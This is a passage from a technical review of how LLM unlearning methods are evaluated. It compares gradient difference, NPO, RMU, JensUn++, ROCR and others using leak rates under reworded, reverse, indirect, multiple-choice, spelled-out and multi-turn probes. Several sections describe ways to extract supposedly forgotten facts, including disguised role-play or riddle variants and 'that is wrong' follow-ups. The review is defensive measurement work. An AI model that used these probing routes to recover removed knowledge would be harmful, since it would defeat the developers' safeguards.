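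Raising PDU's retain weight from 0.25 to 1 raised the leak rate from 20% to 76%, and the whole increase came from reverse questions. General knowledge and fluency barely changed, so a developer checking only those would have missed the extra leakage. PDU is supposed to adjust this weight during training, so the swept value is presumably only a starting point, but it still made a large difference.

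Stronger settings do not always reduce leaks. When the learning rate for NPO on Ministral increased from 1e-6 to 2e-6, the leak rate rose from 20% to 40%. With gradient difference on Llama, retain weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 gave leak rates of 68%, 0%, 4% and 60%. The sweeps list only one result per setting, so some of this variation could be chance. Developers have to measure a model's unlearning strength because they can't infer it from the settings.

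Peleg and colleagues aimed for good fluency and an answer quality of at least 40%. If a method also kept enough retain knowledge, they preferred a setting that leaked less than 4% to one with slightly better retain accuracy. The minimum answer quality affects the ranking. PDU on Llama leaked 36% of the facts at an answer quality of 39.9%, just under the target, and 20% at 21.5%, so a lower minimum would have made it look much better at forgetting.

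The answer quality score is uncertain. When the order of the two answers was swapped, the judge contradicted itself in 55% of cases, excluding those it called a tie both times. The team therefore counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders. Human raters still thought the judge was too harsh on JensUn++ and too lenient on PDU.

This tuning limits what the final comparison can show in two ways. The leak rates in the sweeps include indirect questions that training had left out, so the held-out probes on the Challenger topic probably influenced the settings. The team also tuned on that topic alone. It then used gradient difference with the same settings to unlearn four topics together from Llama. The settings were nearly adequate for the Challenger topic, where the model leaked 24% of the facts, but much too weak for the Salem witch trials, where it leaked 96%.

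### Matching how much the models have forgotten

Some runs in the sweeps happen to forget equally well on the same test, so their accuracy on retain questions can be compared directly. On Llama, gradient difference, JensUn and JensUn++ each have a setting that leaked none of the Challenger facts. Their retain accuracy at those settings was 41.4%, 48.8% and 50.5%, against 51.1% for the original model.

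Skow and colleagues deliberately match models on residual access, the fraction of the likelihood gap between the original and retain-only models that remains after unlearning. If the original model gives the correct answer a likelihood of 0.90 and the retain-only model gives it 0.10, an unlearned model at 0.30 has a residual access of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.

Their stopping rule uses the share of the gap that unlearning has closed. They check the model at short intervals during training and keep the first checkpoint that meets both of these conditions:

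- Unlearning has closed at least 95% of the gap on average across the source languages, meaning the languages of the forget data.
- It has closed at least 90% of the gap in every one of them.

In the example, the likelihood would have to fall to 0.14 to close 95% of the gap and to 0.18 to close 90%. A model that closed 100%, 98% and 88% of the gap in three languages would pass on the average (95.3%) but fail because the third language is below 90%.

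The rule holds forgetting fixed on the trained questions, which makes the held-out results easier to interpret. When Skow and colleagues unlearned facts in a single language, SimNPO closed 97.2% of the gap in that language and RMU closed 100.2%. When both the question and the answer were in other languages, SimNPO closed 81.8% and RMU closed 63.5%. RMU produced slightly more forgetting on the trained questions, so weaker unlearning can't explain why it produced less in the other languages.

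A matched comparison can still mislead in several ways.

**An average can hide facts that the model has not unlearned.** The rule uses the mean likelihood over 100 forget facts per language. If all the facts started with similar gaps to the retain-only model, and 95 fell to its level while five did not change, the average gap would close by 95%, but the model would still give the answers to those five.

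**Averaging across languages can hide leaks when a method forgets too much in some of them.** Residual access can be negative, so one language at −0.30 and another at +0.30 average to zero, although the second still leaks. In the single-language tests, gradient difference closed 110.5% of the gap on average when both question and answer were in other languages, but 26.2% of the gap remained in the language where it did worst.

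**The models can differ in how damaged they are.** Skow and colleagues applied the same rule to models that unlearned in one, three and six languages. These models count as equally unlearned in their source languages, but a judge classed 3%, 13% and 17% of their answers to forget questions, respectively, as gibberish.

The likelihood is measured on only one wording of the answer. Because of the squeezing effect, a model could meet the threshold and still be likely to produce a paraphrase of the same fact.

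The rule also needs a retain-only model. A developer without one can match the leak rate on the trained questions instead, though leak rate is a much coarser measure than likelihood.

### Matching how much the models have kept

The alternative is to hold retained knowledge fixed and compare forgetting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this after training by mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models:

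mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

α ranges from 0, which gives the original model, to 1, which gives the fully unlearned one. If a weight was 0.50 originally and 0.30 after unlearning, an α of 0.6 gives a mixed weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.38.

They choose the largest α that keeps a set share of the original model's recall of non-forget data. To measure recall, they use extraction strength:

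extraction strength = 1 − (smallest number of answer tokens the model needs before it completes the rest exactly) ÷ (length of the answer)

If the model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to reproduce the other seven, its extraction strength is 0.7. Wang and colleagues preferred this score because it was the most robust of five candidates to attacks such as relearning and jailbreak prompts, meaning that a model's score before an attack predicted its score afterwards well.

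They considered tuning each method's settings to the same level of retention instead, but small changes in the settings had large effects, and even intensive tuning often failed to reach the level they wanted. Mixing changes the model smoothly and doesn't require another training run.

Calibration by mixing changed the assessment of gradient ascent and NPO. Without it, gradient ascent had an extraction strength near zero on both forget and retain data, so the model was useless. NPO kept more knowledge but had not forgotten enough. With tuned retain weights, older methods such as gradient difference were competitive.

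The table shows extraction strength after calibration for Phi-1.5, a small language model, with 5% of the TOFU authors unlearned. "KL" is the variant of gradient difference whose retain term penalizes departures from the original model's predictions. The paraphrased column uses reworded versions of the same question-answer pairs.

| Method | Retain data | Forget data, training wording | Forget data, paraphrased |
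|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Gradient difference | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| KL | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Gradient ascent caused the most forgetting on the training wording and the least on the paraphrases, where its score barely changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the training text. This illustrates why a strong result on the trained questions is poor evidence of generalization.

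The calibration was approximate. The models in the table kept between 86% and 101% of the original model's score on retain data, so gradient difference and KL may have forgotten more partly because they lost more of that score. The ranking also changed across the two models and three forget set sizes, and gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL and NPO each came first on paraphrases at least once.

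Mixing can weaken a method but not strengthen it, because α stops at 1. If a developer ends NPO's training too early, the calibrated NPO model will still have forgotten too little. Poor settings can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues chose layer 21 and a scale of 2 for RMU in a search. With these settings, unlearning 10% of TOFU from Llama 2 7B lowered the score on the forget set only from 0.83 to 0.75. The results of Dang and colleagues on Zephyr 7B suggest that such a small scale would barely move the activations in a late layer, so the small drop may reflect the settings more than the objective.

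Extraction strength also counts only exact wording, so a model that gives the right fact in slightly different words can score zero. This may be why gradient difference scored almost nothing on paraphrases while still reproducing much of the original text.

The choice of retain data is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues calibrate on the same pool of data that the retain term uses. In the NPO sweep above, accuracy on reworded retain questions rose to 92.0% while general knowledge and fluency collapsed. Calibrating on such questions could lead researchers to accept a model that no longer writes usable text.

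Models matched on retention can also differ in how much they forget on the trained questions. If one model leaks more than another on the held-out probes, its unlearning may generalize worse, or it may have forgotten less to begin with. Matching on forgetting is more informative for a developer who wants to know which objective generalizes best, as long as every model also meets a minimum standard of utility.

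### A procedure for comparing objectives

1. **Sweep each method separately.** Vary the learning rate first and then the retain weight, and repeat the sweep for each model and forget set. Extend the range until one end leaks clearly and the other does clear damage, and give every method about the same number of runs. This takes a lot of compute. The search by Peleg and colleagues on Llama 3.2 3B alone took 96 hours.

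2. **Fix a utility floor and discard every setting below it.** Choose the floor before looking at any leak rates. It should cover general knowledge, the fluency of ordinary answers and accuracy on retain questions that were not used in training. With a floor of 40% for answer quality, the NPO run at 9 millionths passes and the two stronger runs fail.

3. **Match forgetting on the trained questions.** Use the 95% and 90% thresholds if a retain-only model exists, and a common leak rate if not. Check each trained form separately, as Skow and colleagues do for languages. Otherwise, the PDU models with retain weights of 0.25 and 1 would look equally unlearned on direct questions, although one leaks nine times as much on reverse questions. If a method can't reach the target without falling below the floor, report that as its result instead of relaxing either one.

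4. **Only then read the held-out probes.** Run them on the chosen checkpoints and don't go back to adjust the settings, because that would turn the probes into tuning data. Repeat the training with several random seeds. With 25 facts, a gap of 4 points between two methods is a single fact, and another run could easily reverse it.

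## Testing with reworded, reversed and indirect questions

Two tests from the same research group at the University of Tübingen measure how far forgetting carries over to other English questions. Singh and colleagues reworded each forget question many times. Ten months later, Peleg and colleagues added reversed questions and questions that don't name the topic. The group also designed JensUn and JensUn++, the two refusal methods that score best in its tests, so their lead should be treated with some caution.

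### Rewording the question

Singh and colleagues wrote 100 forget questions about five historical events, among them the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The answers are specific names, dates and places, which a model can rarely guess. Guessable answers are a problem when a single correct reply counts as a leak. For example, TOFU includes yes-or-no questions, and a model that guesses at random on 15 rewordings of one will almost certainly be right at least once.

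Three small language models each wrote five rewordings of every question. The team asked the unlearned model each rewording twice, once alone and once after three retain questions with their answers, which encourage the model to answer. A fact counted as leaked if any of these roughly 30 replies revealed it. A fourth language model wrote the rewordings used in training, so the test wordings were new to the unlearned model.

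Another language model judged the replies because the usual word-overlap score handles rewording badly. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the correct reply "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5, while the incorrect reply "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. Six people checked 360 of the model's judgments and mostly agreed with them.

Strict counting made every method look worse. After a short unlearning run, it raised RMU's leak rate by 43 points compared with asking each question once. But it also raised the rate of the original model, which had unlearned nothing, by 31 points to 76%. Much of the increase therefore reflects how unreliably a small model answers any single wording. The kind of rewording also matters. After SimNPO, Skow and colleagues found that rewordings that changed a modal verb gave the most remaining access to the unlearned knowledge.

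The table shows the main results after longer training with five rewordings of each question. An answer quality of 50% again means that ordinary replies are as good as the original model's.

| Method | Leak rate, Llama 3.2 3B | Leak rate, Phi-3 Mini | Retain accuracy, Llama | Answer quality, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 82% | 60.1% | 50% |
| Gradient difference | 2% | 2% | 46.8% | 22% |
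| NPO | 6% | 1% | 44.8% | 27% |
| SimNPO | 32% | 45% | 50.4% | 10% |
| DPO | 32% | – | 54.3% | 42% |
| RMU | 12% | 43% | 59.1% | 37% |
| Refusal with KL loss | 1% | – | 51.3% | 36% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 56.0% | 48% |

Unlearning carried over almost completely to new wordings with several objectives, but not with SimNPO, although SimNPO beat NPO on TOFU in the paper that introduced it. In this test, SimNPO leaked five times as many facts as NPO on Llama and gave by far the worst ordinary answers of the methods in the table. DPO's leaks are consistent with its tendency to stall once the refusal becomes likely.

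The KL row shows a method with the same refusal target as JensUn that differs only in how it measures the distance between distributions. The two leaked almost equally little, so the choice of divergence had almost no effect on how well forgetting generalized. However, the KL version damaged ordinary answers more.

The Phi-3 experiments reuse the settings tuned for Llama, so RMU's jump from 12% to 43% may be due more to those settings than to the objective.

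Training on rewordings made little difference to leak rates. Singh and colleagues also trained for 60 epochs on the original wording alone, which gives the model as many examples as ten epochs on six wordings. The leak rate was then 0% for gradient difference, 3% for NPO, 29% for SimNPO and 0% for JensUn, all within 3 points of the rates in the table. Rewordings did protect other knowledge in some cases. NPO's retain accuracy was 44.8% with them and 14.1% without them.

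The type of training text made a bigger difference. On RWKU, the models unlearned ten famous people at once from paragraphs about them, and the team asked plain questions in ten wordings each. NPO leaked 50% of the answers, gradient difference 22% and JensUn 6%. NPO had leaked only 6% when it was trained on question-answer pairs. This counts against the idea that unlearning from running text generalizes better, but NPO was probably also applied less strongly in this run, since the model's ordinary answers stayed nearly as good as the original model's. JensUn reduced accuracy on related questions from 60.8% to 42.4%, and its leak rate rose to 17% when the team doubled the number of people without retuning.

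Singh and colleagues also tried giving the first few tokens of the answer as a hint and rewriting questions as fill-in-the-blank prompts. On the models trained for 60 epochs, these probes exposed one more fact for NPO and none for any other method. The team concluded that rewordings, with and without retain questions placed before them, were enough.

That conclusion was premature, because the added probes still ask for the same answer as the training questions and name the same topic. Of the 20 forget questions on Challenger, 18 name the shuttle.

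### Asking from another direction

SUITE, the test set by Peleg and colleagues, covers four real topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For Jobs and Spears, a model must forget sensitive details about the person but still know the rest. Gemini 3 Pro drafted 25 facts per topic, and the team checked them with ChatGPT and by hand.

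SUITE tests each fact with a direct, a reverse and an indirect question. For the time the Challenger broke apart, the reverse question is "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" The indirect question asks how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred.

Each question has 15 variants, ten reworded and five fill-in-the-blank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants. The team again asked each variant with and without retain questions in front. Each fact therefore has about 90 chances to leak, three times as many as in the earlier test, and a single revealing reply again counts as a leak.

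The retain questions move away from the topic to be forgotten in up to 16 steps. When that topic is the Challenger disaster, the nearest questions ask about the shuttle apart from the disaster. Later steps cover the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the Chernobyl disaster and the Hindenburg, and the last covers the International Space Station. Other retain questions copy the sentence pattern of a forget question but ask about something unrelated, or test general knowledge.

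### Training on direct questions only

Peleg and colleagues first copied the design of the older dataset to see what earlier tests had missed. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on direct questions about Challenger, with retain questions on five neighboring topics, and then ran all of SUITE. The table gives leak rates, where each fact is again worth 4 points.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question |
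|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The direct column includes questions reworded by a different language model, and all six methods look successful on it. Indirect questions recovered three more facts each for gradient difference, NPO and PDU, and 19 more for RMU. Reverse questions then recovered nearly all the facts for NPO, PDU and RMU.

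The results for NPO and PDU on reversed questions are probably due to their forget losses, which acted on answers such as "73 seconds", while the answer to the reverse question is "Challenger".

RMU's failure fits a different explanation. Its disruption followed the capitalized word "Challenger", which indirect and reverse questions leave out.

The answer to a reverse question is the topic itself, so all 25 reverse questions about Challenger have much the same answer. A model could get many of them right by naming the best-known shuttle disaster, without remembering the detail in the question. This may be why the original model does better on reverse questions than on direct ones. The shared answer also means that the 25 results in the reverse column are not independent, and a method tends to pass or fail most of them together.

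JensUn and JensUn++ generalized to the unseen question types, but they also removed too much knowledge. The original model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle itself correctly, and both methods reduced this to 0%. When asked what year Challenger first flew, the JensUn++ model replied that it was unable to verify the information. The refusal had spread to everything about Challenger, which improved forgetting on reverse questions but also suppressed neighboring facts.

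Singh and colleagues had found refusals or repeated refusal words in only 4.2% of JensUn's replies to retain questions. But those questions were about other events, such as Apollo 11, so testing on them couldn't reveal this problem.

Gradient difference also scored 0% on the shuttle questions, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 64% on general knowledge and from 36% to 6% on unrelated questions with the same sentence pattern. Its low leak rate is therefore weak evidence of generalization. RMU had the worst combination of results, losing every fact the original model knew about the shuttle itself while still leaking every fact about the disaster.

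The older style of test missed some of this loss because it used reworded versions of the retain questions from training. NPO's accuracy seemed to rise to 76.5% on those questions, but it fell from 36.0% to 20.8% on different questions about the same five neighboring topics. Gradient difference and PDU showed the same pattern.

### Adding reverse questions to training

Peleg and colleagues then trained on SUITE's own training set, which adds reverse questions and a much broader retain set.

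| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question | Any question, trained on direct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 4% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| NPO | 8% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 96% |
| PDU | 12% | 20% | 24% | 36% | 92% |
| RMU | 8% | 68% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

In this table, reverse questions test only unseen wordings, because the model has now trained on questions of that type. NPO's fall from 92% to 0% on them shows that it can make the model forget the link in both directions when training includes both, but not that it generalizes from one direction to the other.

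Only the indirect questions remain fully held out. They recovered one more fact for NPO, two more for PDU, 15 more for RMU and none for the other three methods.

The reverse questions explain only part of the improvement. The new retain set also includes questions about the shuttle itself, and the training pairs forget and retain questions as JensUn++ does. Without pairing, NPO's leak rate rose from 12% to 28% and JensUn's from 0% to 12%. The team also chose new settings for the new data. For example, gradient difference ran at a tenth of its earlier learning rate, which probably explains much of the recovery in its retain accuracy from 23.8% to 45.2%.

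RMU didn't benefit from the team's sweep. A learning rate ten times higher still left 76% of the facts leaking, while the general knowledge score dropped to 23.5, slightly below chance. The sweep varied only the learning rate and the loss weights, so RMU might do somewhat better with a different layer or steering scale.

After training on reverse questions, SimNPO still leaked at least 60% of the Challenger facts at every setting in the sweep, and at least 56% through reverse questions alone. This and its 32% in the rewording test suggest that its good results on TOFU don't carry over to facts from a model's original training. Three other methods, which reweight the forget loss or soften its targets, leaked at least 44% at every setting.

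### Four topics in a row

The Challenger results somewhat overstate how well every method works, because the team chose the settings on that topic. In a harder test, the team used the five best methods on three models to unlearn all four topics one after another, with the same settings throughout, and then asked about all 100 facts.

Each cell in the table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 3 3B and Qwen3.5 9B, in that order. The last column covers questions about the closest retained facts, such as Spears's singles and videos. The figures are percentage points lost from the original models' accuracy of 44.0%, 38.7% and 40.0%.

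| Method | Leak rate (%) | Gibberish answers to forget questions (%) | Points lost on the nearest retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 / 88 / 89 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.7 | – |
| Gradient difference | 38 / 6 / 61 | 84 / 94 / 30 | 26.7 / 26.7 / 21.3 |
| JensUn | 14 / 4 / 2 | 77 / 73 / 92 | 18.7 / 14.7 / 1.3 |
| NPO | 29 / 36 / 5 | 25 / 13 / 30 | 20.0 / 13.4 / 30.7 |
| PDU | 33 / 15 / 3 | 80 / 58 / 92 | 13.3 / 20.0 / 26.7 |
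| JensUn++ | 3 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 5.3 / 9.4 / 2.7 |

JensUn++ was the only method with a low leak rate and readable replies on all three models. The other methods' results varied widely between models, and several of their low leak rates came from damaged models.

Qwen leaked only 5% of the facts after unlearning with NPO and 3% with PDU. However, its accuracy on all retain questions fell from 52% to about 30% with both methods, and its ordinary answers were far worse than the original model's (answer quality of 12.5% and 8.1%). Ministral leaked 6% after unlearning with gradient difference, but 94% of its replies to forget questions were gibberish. Gibberish replies rarely contain the fact, so they count as successes in the leak rate.

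JensUn leaked about as little as JensUn++ on Ministral and Qwen, where the main advantage of JensUn++ was that it refused properly while JensUn mostly produced nonsense. On Qwen, JensUn lost slightly less than JensUn++ on the nearest retained facts, by one question out of 75, although Peleg and colleagues write that JensUn++ lost the least.

These losses are still a problem for JensUn++. When asked which friend went with Steve Jobs to India in 1974, a trip unrelated to his illness, the original Llama named Dan Kottke, while the JensUn++ model refused to answer.

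On Llama, methods that worked on Challenger did not always work on other topics. After unlearning all four topics, models trained with gradient difference, NPO and PDU leaked no facts in response to reverse questions about Challenger, but leaked 72%, 80% and 60% of the facts, respectively, in response to reverse questions about the Salem witch trials. The Salem training set also included reverse questions, so a lack of training on them doesn't explain the difference. A likely cause is that the settings were tuned on Challenger, but that doesn't explain why reverse questions leaked so much more than other question types.

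Unlearning all four topics at once changed the results again. The three models leaked 8%, 0% and 10% with JensUn++, and 8%, 20% and 4% with JensUn. With PDU they leaked 62%, 64% and 38%, much more than after sequential unlearning.

Disguised questions exposed less leakage than reverse questions. Peleg and colleagues wrote ten disguised variants of each direct question, including scrambled word order, role-play, riddles and letters replaced by digits. After sequential unlearning, these variants raised the overall leak rate by at most 2 percentage points for any method. On Llama, for example, they recovered 3% of the facts after unlearning with NPO, while reverse questions recovered 20%.

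### The objective or the training questions?

Training on SUITE instead of direct questions alone changed NPO's leak rate on Challenger by 84 points and PDU's by 56, but changed the rates for gradient difference and JensUn by only 12 points each and for JensUn++ by 4. It narrowed the gap between NPO and JensUn++ from 92 points to 12, or three facts. Most of NPO's apparent failure to generalize therefore came from its training questions. RMU's leak rate did not improve with the same data, so the training questions were not its main obstacle.

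Indirect questions give the fairest comparison of the objectives because no method trained on them. The next table counts the facts, out of 100, that models revealed after sequential unlearning when asked indirectly but not when asked directly.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| JensUn | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| NPO | 7 | 7 | 4 |
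| PDU | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 2 | 3 |

On Llama, PDU leaked none of the 100 facts when asked directly, but 20 when the questions left out the topic's name. JensUn++ leaked the fewest facts through these indirect questions on Llama and Ministral, though on Ministral it leaked only one fewer than JensUn. On Qwen, JensUn and PDU both leaked fewer than JensUn++, but more than 90% of their replies were gibberish. The comparison also slightly favors methods that leak many facts through direct questions, because they have fewer left to reveal.

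The evidence for JensUn++ is good but narrower than its headline results suggest. Of the objectives tested, it generalized best to questions not used in training, and it did so without making the models produce gibberish. Across the three models, nine facts leaked in total, eight of them only through indirect questions, the one kind of question left out of training.

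## Testing with other answer formats

SUITE varies the question widely, but the model always has to reply in words. Users can also ask a model to choose from a list or spell out its answer, and in those formats it may still reveal a fact that it no longer states in sentences.

### One fact in four formats

Ye and colleagues, who designed ROCR, also built ORT (June 2025), a benchmark for this problem. It tests models on each of 200 public figures with plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions and questions whose answers the model has to spell letter by letter. For Tamsin Oduya's birthplace, the answers would be "Lisbon" in the first two formats, "B" in the third and "L-i-s-b-o-n" in the fourth.

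The score is the percentage drop in the probability of the right answer relative to the original model, so a higher score means more forgetting. The results are for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Rejection tuning | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
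| ROCR | 71% | 60% | 24% | 29% |

Every method is less than half as effective on multiple choice and on spelling as it is on plain questions. Ye and colleagues call this form-dependent bias, meaning that unlearning depends heavily on the form of the training samples and often fails when the same knowledge appears in another form.

The effect of answer format is clearest with the refusal methods. Rejection tuning beat gradient ascent and NPO on plain questions but hardly affected multiple choice. "I don't know" is a natural reply to a question, but it doesn't fit a blank in a sentence and isn't one of the lettered options. Rejection tuning did better on requests to spell something out, perhaps because these can still be answered in words. Gradient ascent and NPO, which act on the word "Lisbon" itself, worked slightly better on blanks than on plain questions.

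ROCR came first in all four formats, but the same team designed the benchmark and the method. The methods' effect on plain questions ranges from 42% to 71%. Gradient ascent kept a larger share of its effect on multiple choice (20%, down from 42% on plain questions) than ROCR did (24%, down from 71%).

Unlearning can fail in two opposite ways. The model can forget a fact in some formats but still reveal it in others, as in the table. Unlearning can also make the model do badly in a whole format, whatever the question is about.

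On a Mistral model, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% on the forget facts, more than any figure in the table above, but it also cut that probability by 72% on retained facts. The model had probably lost much of its ability to spell out any answer, so only the 8-point difference can be attributed to forgetting these particular people. A developer who tested only the forget facts would have mistaken this for the best result on the benchmark.

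### Allowing for guesses

Percentage drops aren't comparable across formats, because a model that never learned the fact scores differently in each. It gives the right city a probability close to zero on an open-ended question about a birthplace, but gives the right letter about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice question if it spreads probability evenly over the options.

The original Llama model gave the right letter an average probability of 71%. Forgetting everything would lower this to chance, or 25%, a relative fall of only 65%. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the original probability and chance that unlearning closes. This is similar to the matching rule of Skow and colleagues, but with chance in place of the retain-only model.

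After ROCR, the average was 54%. With four options, ROCR closed (71 − 54) ÷ (71 − 25) = 17 ÷ 46, or 37%, of the gap between the original average and chance. That share would be 45% with three options and 33% with five. On plain questions, where chance is close to zero, ROCR lowered the score from 46% to 13%, closing about 72% of the gap.

All the methods started from the same model, so the same correction applies to each.

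| Method | Plain questions, fall | Multiple choice, fall | Multiple choice, gap to chance closed (four options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 20% | 31% |
| NPO | 47% | 20% | 31% |
| Rejection tuning | 58% | 6% | 9% |
| DPO | 49% | 4% | 6% |
| ROCR | 71% | 24% | 37% |

The correction makes gradient ascent look much better. Gradient ascent closed 31% of the gap on multiple choice and 42% on plain questions, so most of its modest effect carried over to multiple choice, though general damage to the model could explain part of that. The refusal methods still barely affected multiple choice, so the scoring method doesn't explain their failure.

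In a spelling test, a model that has already written "L-i-s-b-o" doesn't need to know anything about Oduya to add the "n". A score averaged over letters will therefore stay well above zero even when the model has forgotten the fact, and correcting for this requires knowing how guessable each name is.

### Choosing a letter and writing the answer

An unlearned model can give an answer letter a probability below chance, because it can move probability away from all four letters and towards a refusal or gibberish. Most multiple-choice tests don't detect this because they record only which of the four letters has the highest probability.

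Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (October 2025). For the refusal methods, they first used GPT-4o to rewrite the biology texts as questions and answers. They then scored each model twice on the WMDP questions, once by its highest-rated answer letter and once by its written answer. A separate model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one, and the score was the share that did.

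The written test still lists the four options in the question, so a model that guesses can be right about a quarter of the time. Two worked examples also show the model how to reply, in the form "C. tiger". The test measures whether the model can produce a usable answer when it sees the options, but not whether it would reveal the fact without them.

NPO and RMU had almost the same letter accuracy, at 28% and 27%, but their written scores could differ a lot, for reasons that can be seen in the logits.

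- NPO had pushed the logits of all four letters close to zero and made them nearly identical, while giving much higher logits to meaningless tokens. When asked to write, the NPO model produced "@nate" five times in a row.
- RMU had kept the four letters at about their original level but changed their order. Its written reply was a string of ordinary words that had nothing to do with the question.

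NPO's 28% therefore comes from ranking four tokens the model would never have written, so it is very weak evidence of whether the model still knows the answer.

Scores for written answers, like leak rates, also count gibberish as forgetting. Methods that lower the probability of the forget text, such as NPO, generally did best on both forgetting scores. When Fan and colleagues also counted general ability, the order reversed, with representation steering first, refusal methods second and probability-lowering methods last. The best methods in these groups were RMU, DPO and SimNPO, respectively.

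The claim that multiple-choice scores hide such damage seems a bit strong for NPO. It scored 46% on MMLU against 60% for RMU, which would already make a developer suspect damage. The gap was larger when the models had to follow instructions and solve arithmetic problems in writing.

Gradient ascent gives a more extreme example. *RA²* (2026), which introduces a steering method, measured the probability of complete answers, meaning the option's letter and text. On 500 general knowledge questions, the average log-likelihood was −3.5 for the original model, which corresponds to a probability of about 3% for the exact wording. After gradient ascent it was −436, so the model could practically never produce the answer. A letter score can't fall far below 25% on the same questions, however badly the model is damaged. When asked for free-form answers, models trained with gradient ascent or gradient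 difference produced only degenerate text.

Forcing a choice between four letters is also unfair to models that have learned to decline. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) deals with this by adding a fifth option, "I don't know", and it also puts the forget questions in six layouts. One layout changes only the line breaks, and another reminds the model to choose the fifth option if it isn't confident. The fifth option lets a developer count how often a model declines instead of treating its forced guess as knowledge. But a model that always chooses it might still rate the right answer above the other three, and the developer would have to remove the fifth option to find out.

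### Telling the model that it was wrong

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (March 2026), Pan and Wang similarly took away the model's first answer. They tested RMU, as well as gradient ascent and NPO with and without retain terms, on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Zephyr 7B. The forget set was again the WMDP material, and every test question had four options.

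Each model answered a question and then got one of three follow-ups.

1. The user asks the model to reconsider its answer carefully, without saying whether it was right.
2. If the answer was wrong, the user says so and asks for the correct letter.
3. The user says the same thing, but the test also removes the wrong letter from the choices, so the model can't repeat it.

Suppose an unlearned model answers "Porto" when asked where Oduya was born, and the user replies that this is wrong. A model with no knowledge of her then has a one-in-three chance of picking the correct answer, Lisbon, from the three remaining cities.

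The table covers the biology questions. NPO here uses the same retain term as gradient difference. The last column includes only the questions the model got wrong the first time, for which chance is 33%.

| Model | First answer correct | After "reconsider" | After "that is wrong" | Wrong answers corrected with the wrong letter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 48.9% |
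| Llama, gradient difference | 25.7% | 48.0% | 72.0% | 66.8% |
| Llama, NPO | 25.4% | 52.8% | 70.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 31.9% | 36.8% |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8% | 55.3% | 81.5% | 51.4% |
| Zephyr, gradient difference | 25.5% | 32.7% | 70.0% | 59.8% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.5% | 36.6% | 63.2% | 50.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1% | 29.2% | 39.8% | 34.9% |

The 70% figures are less dramatic than they look, because the user asks for another answer only when the first one is wrong. A pure guesser would get 25% right at first and a third of the other 75% on the second try, for a total of 50%. The last column, which shows the share of wrong answers that the model then corrected, is easier to interpret. After gradient difference, Llama corrected two-thirds of its wrong answers, twice the rate of a guesser. This is higher than the original model's rate, but the two rates aren't directly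 comparable. The original model mostly missed questions that it never knew the answer to, while the unlearned model also missed many that it used to get right.

The "reconsider" follow-up gives the model no information, yet it nearly doubled the accuracy of gradient difference on Llama and more than doubled NPO's. On Zephyr, the gains were 7 points for gradient difference and 11 for NPO.

The cybersecurity results suggest why a model that scores at chance on its first try can do so well on its second. Five Zephyr models, trained with different versions of gradient ascent and NPO, all got 26.57% of their first answers right. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Most probably, each model chose the same letter nearly every time and scored whatever share of the questions had that letter as the answer. Unlearning would then have added a strong preference for one letter on top of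 a ranking of the answers that still reflected what the model knew, and removing the letter would have exposed that ranking.

If this is right, a chance-level score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of forgetting for these methods. The evidence of damage is also less clear. The Llama models unlearned with gradient difference and NPO scored only 27% and 30% on MMLU, against 57% for the original, which suggests that Pan and Wang applied unlearning far too strongly. But a preference for one letter could also produce those scores, and the models might know more general facts than their MMLU scores indicate. Repeating the correction test on MMLU would settle the question.

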